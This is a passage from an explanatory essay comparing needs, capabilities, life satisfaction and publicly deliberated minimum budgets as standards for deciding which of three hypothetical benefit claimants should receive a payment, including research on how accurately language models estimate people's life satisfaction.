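It supports A's claim too, if the list is complete. A can't leave home unaided, and so has few opportunities to work, see friends or take part in local life. In Doyal and Gough's theory that is a loss of autonomy, which eating well doesn't make up for. A helper might remedy this, since autonomy doesn't require going out alone. A's rating of 6 out of 10 suggests that A finds life tolerable, but on Davies's view A would still not have enough. A list of goods could easily miss this. For mobility, Rao and Min's list requires access to public transport, or to a vehicle where one is essential, so A would seem to have enough if a bus stopped outside the door.

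On the facts given, C has no unmet need, as long as "healthy" includes mental health. The official should find out whether the rating of 3 reflects severe depression, because if it does, C may lack autonomy as well. Dissatisfaction alone wouldn't count as a need, although Davies would want to know whether C finds life intolerable.

That leaves A and B, and Doyal and Gough give health and autonomy equal priority. Food can't make up for confinement in one person's life, but that doesn't tell the official whether to relieve B's hunger or A's confinement. The choice might depend on what the money can buy. Suppose £300 a month would pay for all the food and heating B lacks, or for about three and a half hours of help a week for A at £20 an hour. If that isn't enough for A to have a life outside the home, an official who wants to meet as many needs in full as possible should pay B. An official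 who thinks confinement is the worse harm might still pay A. An AI model told only to "go by need" would have to choose between those rules itself.

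## Capabilities as the standard

Doyal and Gough judge people's situations by what they need for health and autonomy. The economist Amartya Sen looks instead at what people are able to do and be. He introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, then restated it and answered some of his critics in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005). The two approaches often agree, since a starving person lacks both food and the opportunity to eat. They can differ over people who choose to go without something they could have.

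### What people can do with what they have

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or voting. A capability is a functioning that a person has a real opportunity to achieve. Permission alone doesn't provide that opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of someone who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

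When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was as badly nourished as a famine victim. Sen points out that Gandhi still had the opportunity to eat, which the famine victim lacked. An official who measured functionings would have reason to send food to both of them, while an official who measured capabilities would send it only to the famine victim. Claimant B, who can't afford enough food, lacks the same opportunity as the famine victim.

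Capability theorists usually prefer to measure opportunities because this leaves people free to live in their own way. But some people, including infants and people with advanced dementia, can't choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is generally accepted that families and governments should make sure such people actually are well fed and healthy. This partly meets Davies's objection to standards that some people can never reach. A scheme would then have to assess some people by their opportunities and others by their actual condition.

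What someone can do with a given income or object depends on conversion factors. A bicycle lets a fit adult who knows how to ride cross town quickly. It is much less useful to someone with a serious physical impairment, a woman whose society disapproves of women cycling, or anyone without decent roads nearby. The impairment is a personal conversion factor, the disapproval a social one and the lack of roads an environmental one. Sen also counts people's position relative to others. He cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes people need "to appear in public without shame" depend on what everyone else wears, so they can cost more in a rich society.

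A and a neighbour each have £1,500 a month, but A is disabled and has to spend £400 of it on disability costs. By income alone, they are equally well off. If the council refunded the £400, they would have the same amount to spend, but the neighbour could walk to the shops while A had to wait for a helper. Without the refund, A has both less money left and less freedom to use it. Deducting disability costs from income accounts only for the difference in money.

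An adviser who considers conversion factors may also find remedies other than cash. A ramp or a reliable escort might help A more than £300 a month, and an adviser asked only about the payment should point this out.

We also have to consider opportunities together. A poor single parent may be able to take a job with a long commute, or to look after the children properly, but not both. An official who checked each opportunity separately would conclude that the parent had both.

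### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

So far the approach doesn't specify which capabilities matter. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten that she considers central to a life with human dignity:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being healthy, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving freely from place to place, being safe from assault, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
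4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them in a way that an adequate education has developed.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear and anxiety blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
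9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum demands that every citizen reach an appropriate threshold in all ten capabilities. She considers a society unjust if it neglects one capability to promote the others, however rich it is. She accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities, but she doesn't think a gain in one capability makes up for a shortfall in another. Her list is a minimum, and she leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached it. In Casal's terms, she accepts the positive thesis of sufficientarianism but doesn't commit herself to the negative one.

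Because the list consists of opportunities, it can include things that many people choose to do without. Unlike Doyal and Gough, Nussbaum can include opportunities for sexual satisfaction, because a monk who declines them still has the capability. Her own example is the American Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in political life. They support other citizens' right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs.

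### Who writes the list

Sen has used lists himself. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help develop what became the Human Development Index, a UN measure of how countries are doing. They based it on a very short list of capabilities that the available statistics could cover. Sen also calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for defining minimal rights against deprivation, but he rejects the idea of one final list for every purpose.

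Leaving a capability off such a list gives it zero weight, whatever the circumstances. Sen argues that when India became independent in 1947, it could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made access to communication important to all Indians. Public argument can also change people's minds about what matters. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedoms that others had overlooked, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

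*Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) leaves both the selection and the weighting of capabilities to public reasoning in each context. If nourishment always ranked above shelter, for example, the smallest improvement in someone's diet would outweigh a large improvement in their housing. Nourishment may deserve priority where people are dying of hunger, and shelter where most people are well fed but lack protection from the weather.

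Nussbaum objects that this leaves too much open. Freedoms conflict, as when a company's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Some are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are bad, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. A just society has to say which freedoms it will protect. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum answers convincingly that injustice is part of the definition of the freedom to discriminate, so it isn't a good thing that some employers misuse.

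She also denies that a nation's opinion settles what its citizens are entitled to. If a country decides that girls don't need schooling, outsiders can still say it is wrong, and their arguments may be sound long before most people accept them.

Nussbaum also wants people with very different views of the good life to be able to endorse her list. She keeps it open to revision, bases it on no religious or metaphysical doctrine, and states its items abstractly so that each country can fill in the details. In her later book, *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she declines to offer any comprehensive account of what is valuable. She thinks a justified list is a basis for persuasion and does not entitle anyone to impose it. She would allow military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases involving crimes against humanity.

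The best reply on Sen's behalf is that people agree on Nussbaum's list because it leaves out the hardest decisions. Few people deny that everyone should be adequately nourished and able to move from place to place. They are more likely to disagree about how much is enough, and Nussbaum leaves such details to citizens, legislatures and courts. An official who adopts her list would therefore still need a public process to set the thresholds. But the list does limit what can be decided, since a council that accepted it couldn't decide that A's confinement doesn't count.

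### What a public process takes for granted

The philosopher Rutger Claassen sides with Nussbaum in *Making Capability Lists* (2011). He distinguishes the political objection that philosophers have no right to make such lists from the objection that they don't know enough to. He argues that Sen's alternative, a public process, also depends on philosophy because it needs a theory of democracy.

Suppose a council chooses its list at evening meetings in the town hall. A can't get there without help, and the people who do attend may never think of confinement. We can call these meetings unfair only if we already believe that everyone affected should be able to take part. So at least one capability, the ability to take part, matters before the discussion begins.

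Claassen also denies that philosophers who write capability lists bypass democracy, because they can propose the lists as citizens and the public can reject the lists. He suggests that philosophers can be cautious and draw on actual public debates and other evidence. He adds that, ironically, this may expose them to more political criticism, presumably because they then seem to speak for the public.

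Morten Byskov, who also works on selecting capabilities, replies that philosophers overestimate how much theory this requires. He seems right about the council, which could let A join by phone without first working out a theory of a decent life. Claassen also faces the problem that philosophers disagree with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of deriving a list. Nussbaum starts from human dignity, Elizabeth Anderson from what people need to escape oppression and function as equal citizens, and Claassen himself from a kind of agency. If these lead to different lists, philosophers can offer the public good candidates, but the public still has to choose among them.

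Sen wants citizens to decide what they have reason to value by examining their values in dialogue with people whose lives differ from theirs. Jansson (2016) objects in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* that this assumes personal autonomy is good for people, since the procedure is meant to make them more self-directed and more critical of their own beliefs. The procedure can't have established that autonomy is good, because the reason for using the procedure depends on that assumption. It also excludes other ways of deciding what to value, such as following a tradition, a tribal leader or a religious text. Byskov mentions Argenton and Rossi's example of a believer who thinks that questioning her faith would condemn her to hell, and who could therefore hardly regard the procedure as neutral.

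Sen might say that he means autonomy in a thin sense, on which people are autonomous if they endorse their own wishes on reflection, whatever those wishes are. Jansson rejects this defence because she thinks that not everyone shares even this thin ideal. Sen also distrusts wishes that deprivation has shaped, so he needs a view about which conditions make a choice really someone's own.

A stronger defence distinguishes private life from public decisions. A believer can accept her elders' word about how to live and still give her fellow citizens reasons when she asks them to pay for something. This defence assumes much less than the view that everybody should live a self-critical life. But it covers only part of what Sen wants, because he also asks people to scrutinise their own values. Jansson herself suggests that he could accept the charge without his approach losing its appeal, and he probably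 should. Anyone who chooses a list has to start from some view of what matters, and Sen's view at least allows people to challenge the result.

### How two lists rank A and B

An official who is told that an AI model will compare claimants by their capabilities learns little more than that it won't rely on income alone. The model still needs a list of capabilities, a threshold for each and a way to weight the shortfalls, and someone has to supply them.

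Nussbaum's list doesn't settle whom the official should pay this month. B falls short in bodily health, for lack of food and heating. A falls short in moving from place to place, and perhaps also in affiliation and play if A seldom sees anyone. Nothing we know puts C below a threshold, although severe anxiety or isolation would count under emotions or affiliation. On present evidence, A and B both have claims of justice, but there is only one payment. Nussbaum's view implies that paying either would leave an injustice to the other, which is a good argument for a bigger budget.

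A council could write a shorter list to suit the fund's purpose. A fund for preventing destitution might count nourishment, warmth and housing, while one for helping people take part in society might count nourishment, getting about and social life. Both lists are defensible and stay close to the basic capabilities in Sen's 1979 lecture. Suppose A can afford food and heating but has few visitors, B has friends nearby, and the official counts how many capabilities each person lacks.

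| Capabilities on the list | What A lacks | What B lacks | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishment, warmth, housing | Nothing | Nourishment, warmth | B |
| Nourishment, getting about, social life | Getting about, social life | Nourishment | A |

The weights, the thresholds and the facts about each person can all change the result. If nourishment counts three times as much as each of the other items, B comes first on both lists. If A's £400 already pays for a helper to take A out twice a week, A has enough mobility when the threshold is one outing a week, but too little when it is one a day. If B can't afford bus fares or presentable clothes, B may also lack a social life, in which case the second list produces a tie.

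The capability standard is still useful here. It takes in facts about A that an income figure leaves out, and on present evidence neither short list gives C a claim. But a model could put either A or B first and truthfully call the result a capability assessment. The official should ask which list, thresholds and weights the model used, and who chose them.

Even a complete set of these wouldn't cover everything that matters. Women tend to live longer than men who receive similar care. Sen argues that a health service aimed only at giving everyone an equal capability to live long would therefore have a reason to treat men more generously than women with the same illness. He considers that unfair, and capabilities can't capture the unfairness because they describe people's opportunities, not how fairly institutions treat them. A council would likewise need separate rules for fair treatment,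 such as giving A and B an equal chance to put their case.

### Opportunities that leave no record

Administrative records usually show what people have done, not what they could have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionings are almost always easier to observe and measure than capabilities. For example, two people might have free bus passes and never use them, one because she prefers to stay at home and the other because he can't get to the stop. Their travel records would be identical, although only the second person lacks a capability.

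For some functionings this matters little. Hardly anyone who can afford food chooses to go hungry for long, so malnutrition is good evidence that someone lacks the opportunity to eat. Staying at home or not voting is much weaker evidence of a lack of opportunity, because many people do so by choice. A model that inferred capabilities from behaviour would therefore be more reliable about problems like B's than A's.

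Records of conversion factors can help estimate a person's opportunities. A file might show that A has an impairment and lives far from a bus stop. But two people with the same impairment on the same street can have very different opportunities if one has a sister next door who drives. A model's estimate of A's opportunities from such a file would mostly reflect the average for people with similar files.

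Sen has suggested a compromise called refined functionings, which describes what people do in light of the alternatives they had, so that fasting counts as different from starving. To apply this to A, an official would have to ask both whether A went out yesterday and whether A could have. The answer might still be wrong, because A may not know what help is available, and someone who has spent years indoors may no longer think of going out as a possibility.

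Accurate answers can also mislead officials who add them up. Two parents may each truthfully say that they could take a demanding job because the other could look after the baby. They can't both do so at once, so counting both opportunities would overstate what the household can do.

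## People's own satisfaction with their lives as the standard

Officials can seldom observe what A could have done, but they can ask A how life is going. Subjective wellbeing is how people rate or feel about their own lives, often measured on a scale from 0 to 10. By those ratings, C has the strongest case, despite having the most money and no known unmet need.

### Satisfaction, mood and getting what you want

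The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It also asks to what extent they feel the things they do are worthwhile, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before.

Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, while momentary feeling is their mood at a particular time. The two can differ, as when a new parent feels exhausted most days but is still very satisfied with life. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains that they also suit different purposes. Researchers who ask people about their mood several times a day can detect the effect of a museum visit, which is too brief to change most people's view of their lives. Questions about life satisfaction are better at detecting lasting changes, such as losing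 a job.

Getting what you want is different from feeling good or being satisfied with your life. A father who wants his estranged daughter to do well gets his wish if she does, even if he never hears about it and his mood and life satisfaction stay the same. Economists usually work out what people want from what they buy, or ask what they would pay for something. But people are often wrong about what will make them happy. Wellbeing researchers therefore compare the wellbeing ratings of people who have a job or a nearby park with those of similar people who don't, rather than asking people whether the job or park would improve their lives.

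### Why people's own ratings might count

The main argument for using satisfaction ratings is that they let people judge their own lives. Two reasonable lists of capabilities ranked A and B differently, so whoever chose the list decided who came first. Asking A and B how satisfied they are with their lives requires no list. A can give confinement as much weight as it has in A's life, and B can do the same with hunger, without having to justify the weighting to an official. People also know things about their own lives that no case file contains.

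Some people claim that a life goes well for someone to the extent that they are content with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, many happiness researchers probably assume this, although some psychologists also count relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A government could use life-satisfaction ratings without taking a side, either because they are good evidence of how people's lives are going or because it thinks officials shouldn't contradict people about their own lives.

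That is a good reason to ask people to rate their own lives, but outsiders still have some influence because they choose the questions. A man nursing his dying wife might say that what he does is very worthwhile and that he was miserable yesterday. The ONS would record both answers, but HM Treasury has a standard monetary value only for life satisfaction, which is a separate question.

### What a point of satisfaction is worth

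A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a gain of one point on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. If two people each gain half a point for a year, their gains also add up to one WELLBY.

HM Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000, and tells analysts to adjust the figure for later inflation and economic growth. This value is still current. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's main manual for assessing spending proposals, refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update that guidance, and that the Chancellor cited the 2021 version in reply and announced no change.

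The lower end of the range comes from health policy. The government already valued a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and HM Treasury assumes that a life as bad as death would rate 1. The difference is seven points, so one point for one year is worth £70,158 divided by seven, or £10,023. A small UK study put the rating for a life as bad as death at about 2, which would raise the result to £11,693.

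The upper end comes from research on income. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income adds about the same number of points. In the study HM Treasury uses, the coefficient on log income is 1.96 when converted to the 0 to 10 scale, so doubling an income adds about 1.4 points. At an income of £M, one more pound adds 1.96/M points, and at that rate a whole point is worth £M/1.96. With average earnings of £30,673, that comes to £15,649. HM Treasury rounds the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and takes the midpoint.

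The second method would make a point worth half as much to someone on half the average income. HM Treasury applies the same value to everyone, for reasons of equity.

Its guidance includes a hypothetical appraisal of two programmes for patients in deprived areas whose doctors refer them for support. The last row of the table uses the £13,000 value.

| | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | £2,000 | £550 |
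| Average gain in life satisfaction over a year | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,158 | £1,000 |
| Value of the gain | About £8,200 | £7,150 |

Both programmes are worth far more than they cost, and the second produces WELLBYs more cheaply. The first helps each patient slightly more, but the extra 0.08 of a point costs another £1,450, or more than £17,000 per WELLBY. That is above the top of HM Treasury's range, so an official with enough money to put every patient through either programme should still choose the second.

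This calculation has no threshold, and a rise in satisfaction from 2 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 8 to 9. In another example, HM Treasury multiplies the income gains of people in the poorest fifth by 2.4 but gives their gains in satisfaction no extra weight. An official who wants to put the least satisfied people first has to add a rule to do so.

### Where enough might lie on the scale

HM Treasury's guidance mentions several points on the scale that could serve as a threshold, although it proposes none of them for that purpose.

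| Possible threshold | What the number describes | Claimants below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A life about as bad as death | None |
| 5 | The lowest score above the range ONS calls "low", which is 0 to 4 | C |
| 8 | The average for people with no health problems | A, B and C |

A life satisfaction threshold of 1 or 2 is far too low for a decent life. A threshold of 8 would class a large part of the population as lacking enough, including many people with no serious complaint. People who describe their health as very bad rate their lives at about 5 on average, so even a threshold in the middle of the scale, which looks the most sensible, would class many seriously ill people as having enough.

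ONS labels scores up to 4 as low to describe the population, not to set the point where the state's duties end. Officials who use that cutoff to decide who gets help need a separate reason for it. They could instead ask each claimant what rating would be enough, but that would favour people with high hopes over people who have given up on anything better.

### Contentment in bad conditions

An adaptive preference is a wish or a level of contentment that has shrunk to fit poor circumstances. Sen and Nussbaum both argue that such preferences make satisfaction a poor guide to what people are owed. Their argument can be set out like this:

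1. People who have been deprived for a long time often stop hoping for what they can't get, because constant disappointment is hard to live with.
2. Satisfaction depends partly on how people's lives compare with their hopes, so it can rise when they hope for less, even if nothing else improves.
3. A badly deprived person can therefore be as satisfied as someone who is comfortable, or more so.
4. What the state owes people depends on how deprived they are, and getting used to deprivation doesn't cancel the debt.
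5. The state therefore shouldn't use satisfaction as its standard of enough.

People seem to get used to some kinds of deprivation more than others. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people were poor, fell further when they were poorer, and showed little sign of recovering while the poverty lasted. So people's ratings of their lives do reflect poverty, at least in a rich country. The study is weaker evidence about people who have always been poor, for whom the argument from adaptation is most worrying.

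People adapt more to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people who become disabled recover roughly 30% to 50% of the wellbeing they lose. They call the calculation illustrative and ask for more research. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* puts the recovery at about 50% for people who can still do most daily activities and about 30% for severely disabled people. If becoming disabled had lowered A's rating by two points, a 30% recovery would leave it 1.4 points below its original level. A survey taken years later would still detect the loss but would understate its original size.

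We can't tell from these figures why people recover. Some may have stopped hoping for much, while others may have improved their lives by learning new skills, finding better equipment or taking up different aims. Only the first kind of recovery supports Sen and Nussbaum, but people in either group could rate their satisfaction at 6.

A common reply to their argument is that overruling people who say they are content is disrespectful. An official who assumes that A's rating of 6 must be an illusion treats A as unable to judge A's own life, and disabled people have good reason to resent that. Contented people may also have thought hard about what matters to them and decided that money isn't very important.

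This is a good objection to telling people that their lives are bad or forcing changes on them, but a much weaker one to offering them help. If the office pays B £300 a month, B can refuse it or spend it on something other than food and heating. B was also asked how satisfying life is, and never said that going hungry was acceptable or that someone else should have the money, so withholding help because of that answer would read far too much into it.

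So the reply doesn't refute the fourth premise, which the argument mostly depends on. Even if few people adapt to poverty, those who do are still owed help. Davies's test of whether people find their lives tolerable had the same problem with people who learn to put up with hunger. But the argument rules out satisfaction only as the whole standard. An official can still treat a low satisfaction rating as evidence that something is wrong, without taking a high rating as proof that a person needs no help.

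### Whether one person's 6 is another person's 7

Ratings are also hard to compare because people may use the scale differently. One person might never give a 10, while another might give a 10 to any life without a disaster. Someone who rates their life a 6 could therefore be as satisfied as someone who rates theirs a 7, or even more satisfied.

The same problem arises between countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey answers from 64 countries. With income, health, employment and other characteristics held constant, average life satisfaction still ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were near the top, and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe near the bottom. The ratings alone can't show whether culture or institutions make people in some of these countries more satisfied,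 or whether people there use the numbers differently.

People's ratings of their own lives can depend on how the survey is conducted. ONS has found that people give significantly different answers by telephone and face to face, and HM Treasury advises against comparing data collected in different ways. It also warns that earlier questions in a survey can affect the ratings.

These problems are less serious for judging policies than for judging claimants. When a study compares the average ratings of large, similar groups with and without a programme, personal scoring habits mostly cancel out, but they can still distort an official's comparison of two claimants' ratings. Unlike people answering an anonymous survey, claimants who learn that a low rating brings in £300 a month also have a reason to give one, and the benefit office can't check whether a rating of 3 is honest.

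### Whether a benefit office could put B last

If the office ranks claimants from least to most satisfied, C comes first with a rating of 3, followed by A with 6 and B with 7. The choice of threshold doesn't change this order, since C is the only claimant below 5 and the furthest below 8.

The office would have to tell B, who can't afford enough food and heating, that the money had gone to C, who is healthy and has almost twice B's income, because B had given a more cheerful answer. The office could say that it respects each person's view of their own life, but it is paying cash, and nothing suggests that C's trouble is a lack of money. If C's answer of 3 reflects grief or depression, C may need treatment or company much more than £300 a month.

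Counting WELLBYs gives a different result, because it measures how much the payment would raise each person's rating, whatever that rating is now. HM Treasury's coefficient on income allows a rough estimate of that increase, assuming the payment lasts a year and each claimant responds to money as the average person does.

| Claimant | Monthly income before and after the payment | Estimated gain in life satisfaction |
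|---|---|---|
| A, after disability costs | £1,100 to £1,400 | 0.47 |
| B | £950 to £1,250 | 0.54 |
| C | £1,800 to £2,100 | 0.30 |

B now comes first because B is the poorest, and C comes last. The calculation doesn't use B's own rating. An adviser that promised to follow "people's own satisfaction" could therefore recommend either B or C, depending on whether it prioritized the lowest ratings or the largest gains.

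A benefit office couldn't reasonably defend putting B last for a payment meant to relieve poverty, but it could defend putting C first for counselling, because low satisfaction is closer to the problem counselling is meant to treat. It could also require staff to talk to anyone who gives a very low rating, since C's file contains no other sign that anything is wrong.

### Ratings estimated by language models

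Most benefit files contain no life satisfaction rating, and surveys are expensive, so an office might have a language model estimate the rating from the rest of the file. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving models details about people who had already rated their own lives for the World Values Survey.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used survey answers from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a description of each person's age, education, income, health, country and other characteristics, and had them predict the person's life satisfaction rating. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. Ordinary regression, fitted to 80% of the survey answers and tested on the rest, was off by 1.37. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the models, because the prompt used a scale from 0 to 10 and the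 survey's scale starts at 1.

The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group a benefit office would most want to find. The models also exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction. They understated the differences between countries, which spanned about three points in reality but mostly one point in the models' predictions. The models did worst in poorer countries with less internet access, probably because their training data contained less text from those places.

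Telling Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors for that region but didn't eliminate them. It also changed Claude's estimates for Latin America, which the added sentence didn't mention.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, covering 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. This time the prompt used the survey's own scale. All six models' satisfaction ratings correctly rose with income, though a little too steeply, and correctly varied more among poor people than among most richer groups.

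But the models' estimates varied much too little from person to person. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of real ratings averaged 2.17 points. The spread was 24% smaller in Gemini's estimates and 60% smaller in GPT's. Powdthavee found the same kind of shrinkage in regression, so it isn't limited to language models. We should expect it from any method that gives a single best guess for each person, because best guesses cluster around the average.

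Shrinkage greatly affects how many people fall below a threshold. Suppose ratings followed a bell curve around 7. With a standard deviation of 2.17, about 8% of people would be below 4. With GPT's 0.86, fewer than one in a thousand would be. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve, so the actual errors are less regular, but Powdthavee found that the models often got the share of very low ratings wrong. They were also only moderately good at identifying the countries where the spread of ratings narrows most steeply from poorer to richer groups.

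A model that saw only the facts about the claimants would probably rate C's satisfaction fairly high, because C is healthy and has the most money, and B's lower, because B is poor and short of food. C's own rating is 3 and B's is 7. The model's estimates would happen to favour B, who is hungrier, but they would no longer represent anyone's view of their own life, which was the reason for using satisfaction. Powdthavee suggests a more limited use, in which researchers identify the groups where a model's estimates vary most and take particular care to check those estimates with real people.

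## What members of the public agree on when they deliberate

An official who wants a standard that reflects people's own views can bring members of the public together, give them time to argue, and record what they agree on. A model's estimates of people's satisfaction can't provide such a standard. Some researchers have asked groups to list what a household needs, and others have asked groups in laboratories to choose a rule for sharing out income.

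There is strong evidence that people agree everyone should have a guaranteed minimum. The evidence that they agree on how high it should be is weak, and the evidence that they agree on what it should pay for is mixed.

### How groups of the public write a budget

The Minimum Income Standard (MIS) is a UK budget for an acceptable standard of living. Researchers at Loughborough University have kept it up to date since 2008. Blackwell, Stone and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version in *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026*. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that works on poverty, funds the research and published the report.

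New groups write the lists from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024, and other groups review them two years later. For the 2026 review, the researchers recruited 13 groups of 7 to 9 people in cities such as Nottingham, Cardiff and Edinburgh. Pensioners discussed what pensioners need, parents discussed what parents and children need, and working-age adults without children discussed what people like themselves need.

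The groups use a definition of a minimum that includes food, clothes and shelter, but also the opportunities and choices people need to take part in society. They apply it to an imaginary person instead of themselves. For example, a group might imagine walking around the home of Charlie, an invented lone parent, and list what should be in it. The group then decides how good each item should be, where Charlie would buy it and how long it should last, and the researchers find out what it costs.

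Experts have a limited role. A nutritionist turns the groups' example meals into a week's menu and suggests changes to make it healthier. Later groups check these changes. Other specialists calculate how much energy it takes to keep the home warm. This is close to the division of labour that Doyal and Gough wanted, except that here the public also decides what counts as a need.

A review group can change an item only if its members have a clear reason and reach a consensus. Otherwise the item stays and the researchers adjust its price for inflation. If a group can't settle an argument, the researchers take it to later groups.

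Some arguments are about small things. In Bristol a man suggested that hair braiding was a luxury, and a mother replied that her mixed-heritage children needed it; the budget covers braiding. Working-age adults also added the cheapest Netflix subscription, at £5.99 a month. Some participants said they could manage with free programmes, but others thought people needed to keep up with what their friends and families were talking about.

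For a single working-age adult, the whole list costs £483 a week, including £137 for rent, £80 for food, and £64 for social and cultural activities.

### Adequate housing that people can't get

Until 2026, parents and pensioners based their budgets on social housing, which councils and housing associations let at low rents. That year, every group decided that households would have to rent privately, as working-age adults without children had already decided in 2014.

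The groups still thought social housing was good enough, but they didn't believe a household could get it within a reasonable time. The expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms ranges from less than a year in Tonbridge and Malling to more than 75 years in Mansfield. A lone father in Cardiff with a disabled son said he faced a wait of at least eight years.

This decision greatly increased the income that some households need.

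| Household | Yearly income needed before tax, renting privately | Same household in social housing | Share of MIS that benefits or pension provide, renting privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single working-age adult | £31,500 | Not given | 24% |
| Lone parent, two children | £67,600 | £59,800 | 36% |
| Couple, two children | £77,400 | £73,600 | 28% |
| Single pensioner | £21,300 | £15,900 | 90% |

The incomes for parents are high partly because they cover full-time childcare. The last column leaves out housing and childcare costs and assumes that working-age adults are out of work.

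Benefits covered 43% of a lone parent's budget in 2025 and 36% in 2026. The 2026 figure would be 44% if the groups had still assumed that lone parents live in social housing. The fall therefore comes from the groups' decision about where a lone parent can expect to live, not from a cut in their benefits.

The groups' decision makes sense for working out what a household has to spend, because Charlie can't pay a social rent on a home that isn't available. But it makes the MIS harder to use as a measure of how high the public's standards are, because Charlie now needs more money for a home that may well be worse. Participants complained that private tenants have less security, and several described damp or slow repairs.

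### The Irish version

Ireland has a similar budget, the Minimum Essential Standard of Living. Thornton, O'Carroll and Smith (2026) report in *MESL 2026* that 220 people in 29 groups spent 110 hours reviewing it between September 2024 and February 2026.

The review for households without children had four stages. Men and women first met separately, partly because they were discussing clothing and personal care. Groups of both men and women then revised the lists, with single people and couples meeting separately. A third set of groups discussed what the earlier ones hadn't settled. Finally, people from rural areas checked the whole budget with the costs in front of them.

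The two countries' budgets cover much the same areas of life, such as food, warmth, clothing, health, transport and a social life. Both include a streaming service and an annual holiday. But they differ in how they meet some of these needs.

| | UK, 2026 | Ireland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home for parents and pensioners | Private rent | Social housing |
| Transport for a family in a city | One second-hand car | Public transport |
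| Holiday for a household without children | A week in the UK, such as a caravan or coach holiday | A cheap package holiday abroad |
| Extra health costs for working-age adults without children | £200 a year for services such as physiotherapy | Private insurance, unless the state covers their care |

Gough's distinction between needs and satisfiers fits this pattern well. Irish groups have kept to the same needs since their previous review in 2018 and 2019, but changed the goods that meet them. Older people replaced the DVD player with streaming and the burglar alarm with a video doorbell.

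Groups in the same country also disagree about satisfiers. Irish working-age adults also discussed the doorbell and eventually classed it as nice to have. Irish parents had replaced private health insurance with a smaller fund for unexpected costs, but adults without children kept the insurance. Older participants argued about whether someone living alone should have a cat or a dog. They chose the cat because it is cheaper, and said anyone who wanted a dog could give up the holiday.

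Irish benefits come much closer to the Irish standard than UK benefits do to the MIS. The Vincentian MESL Research Centre (2026), which produces the Irish standard, compared benefits with needs in 145 test cases. Benefits were enough in one case in five, and met less than 90% of needs in 35%. A couple in a city with one child at pre-school and one at primary school needs €625 a week and gets €609 in benefits, or 97% of what they need. In the UK, benefits cover 28% of the MIS for a couple with children of the same ages.

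The two percentages are calculated somewhat differently. The UK researchers subtract housing costs, while the Irish researchers include a subsidised rent, and only the UK family has a car. Housing assumptions also affect the results within Ireland, where benefits meet 86% of a single adult's needs in Dublin under one state rent support scheme but 67% under another that leaves the tenant to make up the difference. But housing can't explain the whole gap between the countries, since the UK couple would reach only 35% of the MIS if they lived in social housing.

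### Groups that choose a rule for sharing income

Budget groups assume there should be a minimum, so their lists can't show whether people would choose to have one. Laboratory experiments have tested whether they would.

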